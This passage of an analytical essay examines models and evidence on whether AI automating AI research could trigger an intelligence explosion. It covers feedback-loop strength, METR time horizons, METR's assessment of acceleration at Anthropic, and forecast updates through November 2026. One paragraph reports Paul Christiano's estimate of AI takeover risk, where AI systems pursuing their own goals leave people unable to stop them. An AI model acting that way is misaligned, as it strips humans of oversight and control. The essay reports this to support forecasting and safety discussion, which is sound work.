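But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, at least two other inputs need to change. One is the response of capability to efficiency. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a response of 6.5 implies that the index rises by about 17 points a year. If they become ten times as efficient, it implies 25 points a year, which is too fast, since the index took more than a year to rise 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. Keeping the rise at 17 points requires lowering the response to 4.4, which reduces the strength of the loop from 1.2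 to 0.84.

The second correction is to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues leave out inference compute partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before coding agents used much of it. That doesn't justify leaving it out of an estimate from 2026. Suppose inference makes up 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, roughly what OpenAI's statement about its internal coding suggests, while everything else triples. Research effort then grows more than fourfold, which alone lowers the loop's strength from 1.2 to 0.93. Both corrections together bring it back to about 0.6.

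This shows that anyone who changes the efficiency estimate also has to revisit the other inputs, because together they must fit the same history of AI progress. It doesn't show that the original conclusion was right, since the 10% is an assumption.

### Letting revenue pay for chips

So far chips and data have stayed fixed. In the version of the model where they are endogenous, growing output pays for more of both. Some of the new chips train better AI, and others run experiments and AI researchers. The strengths of these routes add to that of the core loop, so the core loop no longer has to reach 1 by itself.

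Cunningham and colleagues allow output to mean either the whole economy's output or a single AI company's revenue, and the choice greatly affects the result. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the index rises by 17 points a year, each point goes with 6 to 7% more revenue. A company that spends a constant share of revenue on training chips then gets an extra loop with a strength of about 0.065 × 6.5, or 0.4. Adding the core loop's 0.6 brings the total to roughly 1, before counting data or chips for research.

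The estimate for the whole economy comes from a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. Spread over 51 index points, that gives a loop strength of about 0.001.

Both figures are rough estimates. The company figure assumes that better AI causes all the growth in revenue, although investors finance much of the companies' spending. It also assumes that chips don't become more expensive. One company can accelerate by outbidding its competitors for chips, but the industry as a whole can expand only as fast as the chip factories do.

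*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory behind this version. It models the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research everywhere. The strengths of these links, including each sector's link to itself, form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the sectors reinforce themselves and one another overall. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue exceeds 1. For example, suppose software and hardware each have a link of 0.6 to themselves and 0.5 to the other. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, but the eigenvalue for the two together is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so their combined growth accelerates.

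In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The rounded condition they published in 2025 helps explain this. Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1, which is the threshold. The 5% elsewhere adds 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research, because they set r for chips at 5. Investment is endogenous in this model, but the result still depends on that estimate and on the automation shares they chose. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, so the speed of automation must be estimated too.

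### Fast progress at narrow tasks

An acceleration in AI research might not change the economy much. The core loop only requires AI to become better at improving algorithms, a narrow skill with quick, clear feedback. Running a company or a hospital requires broader abilities, which may depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add the condition that the benefit to broad capabilities from each improvement in algorithms must not shrink too quickly.

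Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 7 months and raise broad capability by 4, 2 and 1 points. Algorithms are then improving faster and faster, but the yearly gain in broad capability falls from 4 points to 2.7 and then 1.7. Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion for the economy as a whole. They find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not.

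Narrow progress can also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new types of model.

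In a METR experiment published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were more expensive, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on one problem, so it is weak evidence about other research. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a company can't make up for the agents' limits by running more of them.

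### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a given quantity of inference compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips supply no more AI labour but have to spread it over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two separate returns to exceed 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

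The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural-log terms) and staff 2.4-fold (0.86), so the return is 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other estimates cover language-model training and image recognition, which don't exactly match the efficiency measure in the takeoff model.

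The capability return is

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon since 2023 (1.93 per year, a doubling every 131 days), and s is the share of that growth that Tadepalli attributes to software (46%). The parameter k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli sets k to 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. With σ between tasks at 0.61 and the growth rate of research staff, g_R, at 0.86, the return is about 3.5.

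That margin depends on k, which comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, k falls to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work and the return is about 1.4.

To account for such uncertainty, he drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
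|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1 (software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return exceeds 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return exceeds 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of draws that produced a software intelligence explosion, not the probability of one. He chose the ranges for those draws to cover the published evidence, most of which describes earlier AI development. The percentage is also very sensitive to those ranges because the central efficiency return is so close to 1. If he had dropped the lowest of the four efficiency estimates and kept the relative weights of the others, that return would have been about 1.26, and clearly more than half the draws would have produced an explosion.

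He has more confidence that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. He suggests that a government could try to prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency gains, and calculates that the efficiency return would have to fall by only about 6%. This figure assumes that the return is 1.07, but the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

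### Why a 2% share doesn't settle the dispute over chips

Tadepalli used Sobol indices to measure how much each input affects whether an explosion occurs. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variance, the growth of research staff for 11%, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, for only 2%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

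The argument between Epoch AI and Forethought over substitution could still matter, even though σ has a first-order index of only 2%. σ has little influence here because it affects only the capability return, which is usually well above 1 anyway. With the other inputs at their central values, that return is still about 1.35 when σ is zero. The first-order index also leaves out interactions. In many draws efficiency growth is too slow for an explosion whatever σ is, so σ can matter only in the rest. The first-order indices of all six inputs add up to 61%, and interactions account for the remaining 39%.

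Tadepalli's σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and so how well AI labour can replace human labour, but the 2025 dispute was about whether labour of any kind can replace experiments. His model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers but, as he says, leaves out experimental and training compute, so no value of σ can represent a shortage of either.

Including experiments in the model would add a third condition for an explosion. If research requires experiments and their number stays fixed, they impose a fixed ceiling, and none of the draws produces an explosion. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought argued, the ceiling rises, and the result depends on how quickly. A further condition can only lower the 49%, but the model doesn't show by how much.

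Training compute raises a similar problem. One of Tadepalli's four sources traced a gain of nearly 7,000-fold in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from methods whose benefit depends on the scale of training. That leaves a factor of only 2.6 over eleven years, or 0.09 a year in logarithmic terms. If that were the right figure for a company whose training compute has stopped growing, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and no plausible value of the other inputs would produce an explosion. The figure is probably too low, because it comes from years when researchers could count on more chips, so the rate at which algorithms improve with a fixed stock of chips remains unmeasured.

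### Naam's factor of five to ten

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam puts the factor at roughly 5 to 10, though he expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The input most likely to explain the gap is how much research effort responds to AI capability. The table varies only this input and holds the other two at 1 and 6.5. Its values are calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' equation, not taken from Naam's own working.

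| Evidence on AI's contribution | Research gain per index point | Strength of the loop | Factor needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers report a fourfold gain | 9% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Technical workers report a twofold gain | 4% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Technical workers report a 1.4-fold gain | 2% | 0.14 | 7 |
| Inference takes 10% of research spending | 1.5 to 3% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 |

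The reports by technical workers come from a METR survey of May 2026, whose estimates ranged from 1.4- to 2-fold. The last row uses an alternative method that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on each input achieves the same amount, so an input's share of spending shows how strongly research responds to it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates implying that one index point is worth 15 to 30% more inference compute. If inference makes up a tenth of research spending, a point adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort.

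That row matches Naam's range, but the 10% share is again an assumption. By the same method, the loop could reach 1 only if inference made up at least half of research spending. The method also assumes that companies have found the right mix of inputs, which is doubtful when one of them has just increased an input's share 100-fold in six months. If AI is worth more to research than companies have so far paid for it, the value in the last row is too low.

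Naam's main evidence that AI contributes less than benchmarks suggest comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its AI systems succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that rate on METR's coding tasks of three hours. This gap alone doesn't weaken the feedback loop, because if the task length for real research were always a twelfth of that for benchmarks, both would double equally often.

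The lack of change is more informative. OpenAI's result for July 2026 was similar to its average for January through July, even though AI systems kept improving on benchmarks during those months. If research ability really stood still, the response of research effort to better AI was close to zero. But OpenAI's researchers may have given better systems harder tasks of the same length, which would hide an improvement. The success rates also count only work done without help, and AI that needs occasional correction can still save a researcher a lot of time.

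Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 is compatible with these lower figures because it describes the distant stage of his model at which AI does almost all research tasks, while Naam and Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. A loop with a strength of 0.2 or 0.6 today could pass 1 later as AI takes over more of the work, but only if the returns on its improvements stay high until then.

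### Data that laboratories could publish

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues listed figures that they think companies could share, and Tadepalli's results suggest some more.

| What to publish | What it would narrow |
|---|---|
| Training compute of AI systems released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains measured at several training scales | Whether algorithms keep improving when chips are fixed |
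| Inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance, year by year | Tadepalli's efficiency return |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, inference and data, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, and AI's contribution to it |
| Trials that give similar teams older or newer AI systems | Response of research effort to capability |
| Research tasks by length and degree of automation | Tadepalli's capability return |

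Tadepalli considers the growth of efficiency the most valuable thing to measure. In Cunningham and colleagues' equation, the response of research effort matters at least as much. The strength of the loop varies about sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2, across the efficiency estimates in their table. It varies tenfold across the values of the research response considered here, which range from 1.5% per point to the 15% that the growth of research taste would imply.

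Companies could provide some of these figures with little effort. Anthropic has already sorted its research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals. The full list could replace Tadepalli's extrapolation from 15 long tasks. Managers could also guess how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Those guesses would address how far labour and experiments can substitute for each other, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

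Trials with different AI systems would be more expensive, and companies would have to choose between a precise estimate and one that reflects recent progress. If two systems are one index point apart, the trial needs many teams to distinguish a 9% gain in research from a 15% gain. With systems 16 points apart, it only has to distinguish a fourfold gain from a ninefold one, but the result is again an average over more than a year of progress, so a recent increase in AI's contribution would be hard to see.

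## How the forecasts have fared by late 2026

AI progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. But in November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up research by more than the AI 2027 forecasters' newer model had allowed for.

### Grading AI 2027

After the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for that year. It divided the actual rate of change in each measurable quantity by the rate in the scenario, then combined the ratios into one score. The score put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, which the group later revised to about 75%.

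An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in May 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace and in December 2027 at 75%. Both dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario accelerates as AI takes over research, and a slow start would delay that acceleration.

Forecasters who grade themselves choose which predictions count, how to weight them and how to interpret the ambiguous ones. The AI Futures Project did publish its predictions in advance, so anyone who distrusts its grade can redo it. An average can also hide a shortfall in coding ability, which drives the feedback loop. If revenue grew at 110% of the forecast pace and coding ability at 40%, the average would still be 75%. The grade alone also doesn't show whether the forecast did better or worse than simply extending the trends of early 2025.

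### A doubling time that depends on the period

METR's time horizon was the main input to these forecasts, and its estimated growth rate depends on the years and test tasks included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The previous set of tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the AI systems had not changed.

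The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach one working year (2,000 hours), the length Kokotajlo requires for an automated coder. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's November 2025 system, which had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes on the new tasks.

| Data used | Doubling time | Years to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.6 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 2.6 |
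| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 2.1 |

Recent data are usually a better guide to the near future, but the faster growth may have a temporary cause. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been increasing the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning from a small base, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large.

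The longest horizons have also become very hard to measure. METR fits a curve to an AI system's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a system succeeds at most of them, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of task lengths, so METR has to extrapolate.

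The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how unreliable estimates of long horizons are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50%, measured with the old tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80%. So the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If a newer system has an equally flat curve and completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 86 hours. If its true success rate on those tasks is 70%, the horizon is 34 hours, and if it is 90%, 340 hours. With 15 tasks of that length, an error of ten percentage points is ordinary. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. For some tasks, METR uses estimated rather than measured human times.

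This is a serious problem for a model that depends on when the horizon will reach a year. The AI Futures Model is extremely sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to Kwa's note, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, this parameter alone can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Better measurements would have narrowed that range, but they became unavailable just as the horizon got long enough for them to distinguish the curves.

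The forecasters therefore looked for other inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they are five times as fast after 18 months. If the true starting figure is 1.25, reaching that speed takes 24 months, so an error in the starting value has a limited effect on the forecast. But most uplift figures come from people's reports about their own work, and forecasters still have to judge how much uplift would mean that a company no longer needs programmers.

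### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased systems, and had held about 15 interviews. They found that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

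It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this was a guess. It expressed confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but with less confidence, because this assessment had changed several times during the work.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' systems gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the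 normal rate is 20% higher than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 shrinks to 1.6.

The speed-up due to AI depends on both the total and AI's share of it.

| Total speed-up | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Most forecasters worked with an overall speed-up of 1.72, which would require AI to have made a very large difference to research. If half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, and that half did not speed up, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.4 times as fast.

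In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest system made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If the elasticity of research output to labour is one third, a twelvefold gain in labour gives an overall speed-up of 1.6, close to METR's figure. If the elasticity is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, the speed-up is only 1.3. So even if the polls were accurate, they would support quite different conclusions about the pace of progress, depending on the elasticity.

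Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but defended them because the details might help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that one of the most influential measurements in this debate depends heavily on trust in METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic and did not simply repeat the company's account. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the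 company's early warning threshold in July.

### The forecasts of November

Five days later the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again. It had lengthened them in December 2025 and shortened them in April 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which made the scenario too slow. The grade for 2025, which had found it too fast, covered many quantities, while the new comparison covered only how much AI speeds up progress.

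They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to reach these forecasts.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations of the AI Futures Model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
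| Recent growth in research taste, extended | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks, extended | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use figures from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent results would be. The first row has a further problem, because the forecasters got its February date by keeping only the simulations that had predicted such a speed-up by November. In August, even the group's most aggressive set of parameters gave that less than a 4% chance.

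That procedure is correct if the model's equations are right, but a reading that had only a 4% chance under the model is also evidence that they are wrong. Suppose a reader was 90% confident in the equations and thought the same reading had a 30% chance under some other account, such as a temporary burst of progress or a misleading index. After November, the reader's confidence in the equations should fall to about 55%. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had failed and tried changing its structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

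Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had proposed measuring takeoff by economic output, made his own predictions in the same month. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control events and people can no longer stop them. In the lectures transcribed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk within three years high and compared it to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

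Christiano said that these numbers aren't based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events. They are one well-informed person's judgement, so there is no code in which an assumption could be hidden. But readers also have no parameter to change, so they can't tell how much the numbers would move if METR's figure turned out to be 1.4.

Some of this shift came from evidence that was already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. In a later post, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

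### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. In September he argued that the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself, and in November he added newer figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. AI could complete research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long.

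METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the skilled outsiders who set the benchmark times. Naam also acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned of a difference. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, and both horizons doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by a constant 20 months.

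Naam's better argument is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, real research could remain hard to automate long after AI has mastered the tests. But even on the faster trend, the horizon would double only about once in four months. If success rates decline with task length as gradually as METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the 80% horizon corresponds to a change of only six or seven percentage points in the success rate. As with the July figures, slightly harder tasks could have hidden that much progress. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing.

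Forecasters who rely on METR's report can also answer that the two sets of data measure different things. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, while Naam counts tasks that AI finishes without help. Suppose AI can do 60% of a researcher's work in pieces of no more than 15 minutes each, and checking and fixing the results takes a fifth of the time the researcher used to spend on those pieces. The researcher then needs 52% of the original time and works 1.9 times as fast, even though the AI handles only short tasks.

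So a doubled pace at Anthropic and a horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI could both be right, but they have different implications for what comes next. Assistance of this kind can never make the researcher more than 2.5 times as fast, because the researcher still has to do the other 40% of the work. A superhuman AI researcher has to do that part too, and it probably contains most of the long and vaguely defined tasks on which Naam's data show slow progress.

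Other critics accept that progress has accelerated but question why. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that some of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely confirmed METR's findings but came to think that experimental compute was a likely driver. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. If extra experiments caused much of the speed-up, it is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, and it will continue only as long as companies can keep buying chips at the same rate.

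### The record of expert panels

Expert panels have mostly underestimated progress on several benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition: AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

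Even if forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks, the true date may still be far from the one the models give. Suppose a panel expects progress of ten points a year on some scale and the actual figure is 15. If the remaining distance is as the panel estimated, its date moves from 2050 to 2042, which is still 15 years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. Most of the disagreement is about how far AI still has to go and whether progress will accelerate, and results on current benchmarks aren't very direct evidence about either.

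The modellers' record is mixed. AI 2027 overestimated progress for 2025, while the August 2026 version of their newer model underestimated it for November. Forecasts based on individual judgement have also been wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts had been much too conservative. These cases are too few to rank methods, but they suggest that errors of a year or two in either direction are normal, even over short periods.

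### From automated research to everything else

Tadepalli objects mainly to the last step in the November forecasts. METR's report is about AI that does AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that such AI may arrive soon, but think that progress in other fields will then depend on things like collecting data outside the laboratory. METR did not examine whether that is true.

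The probability of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is the probability that AI research becomes fully automated in time, multiplied by the probability that superintelligence then follows quickly. If the METR report raises the first from 20% to 60%, someone who puts the second at 70% moves from 14% to 42%, while someone who puts it at 20% moves from 4% to 12%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between their forecasts has grown from 10 percentage points to 30.

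The same reasoning applies to any forecast that has been right so far. Events up to late 2026 test the growth of chips, the recent trend in capabilities and the help that AI gives to human researchers. They hardly test how fast ideas get harder to find when AI does all the research, how small experiments can get and still be useful, or how well research skill carries over to other work. The same limitation applied to the growth curves' agreement in their first year and to World3's match with the decades before its turning point.

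Some observations in 2027 would distinguish the rival views much better.

| Observation | If AI research is about to automate itself | If the speed-up is temporary or narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, with spending growing as before | Rises at more than twice the old rate, and keeps speeding up | Stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| Length of OpenAI's research tasks at 80% success, for an unchanged mix of tasks | Goes from minutes to days | Reaches one or two hours at most by October |
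| Progress of teams whose experimental compute has not grown | Speeds up about as much as that of other teams | Speeds up much less |
| Work without quick, clear scores | Improves within months of AI research | Improves much more slowly |

The second row is probably the easiest to check, because OpenAI already publishes the data. The 16-minute horizon would reach about two hours in October 2027 if it doubles every four months, or 45 minutes if it doubles every eight. Both are far short of what a superhuman AI researcher would need, so the arrival of one in 2027 would have to appear as a sharp break in that trend. The first row needs more careful interpretation, because one company can speed up by catching up with others or by buying more chips.

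Forecasters could also say in advance what would change their minds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author said he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he came to believe the gain was that large, which he thought very unlikely. By his definition, a fourfold gain meant Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour, with no AI.

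A missed date will be harder to interpret, because the AI Futures Project and Christiano both made their forecasts on the condition that developers don't slow down, and both have called on developers to slow down. If companies do slow down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, that won't show whether the forecasts were right. The best evidence will then be the trends from before the slowdown, which will be more useful if the companies have published them.
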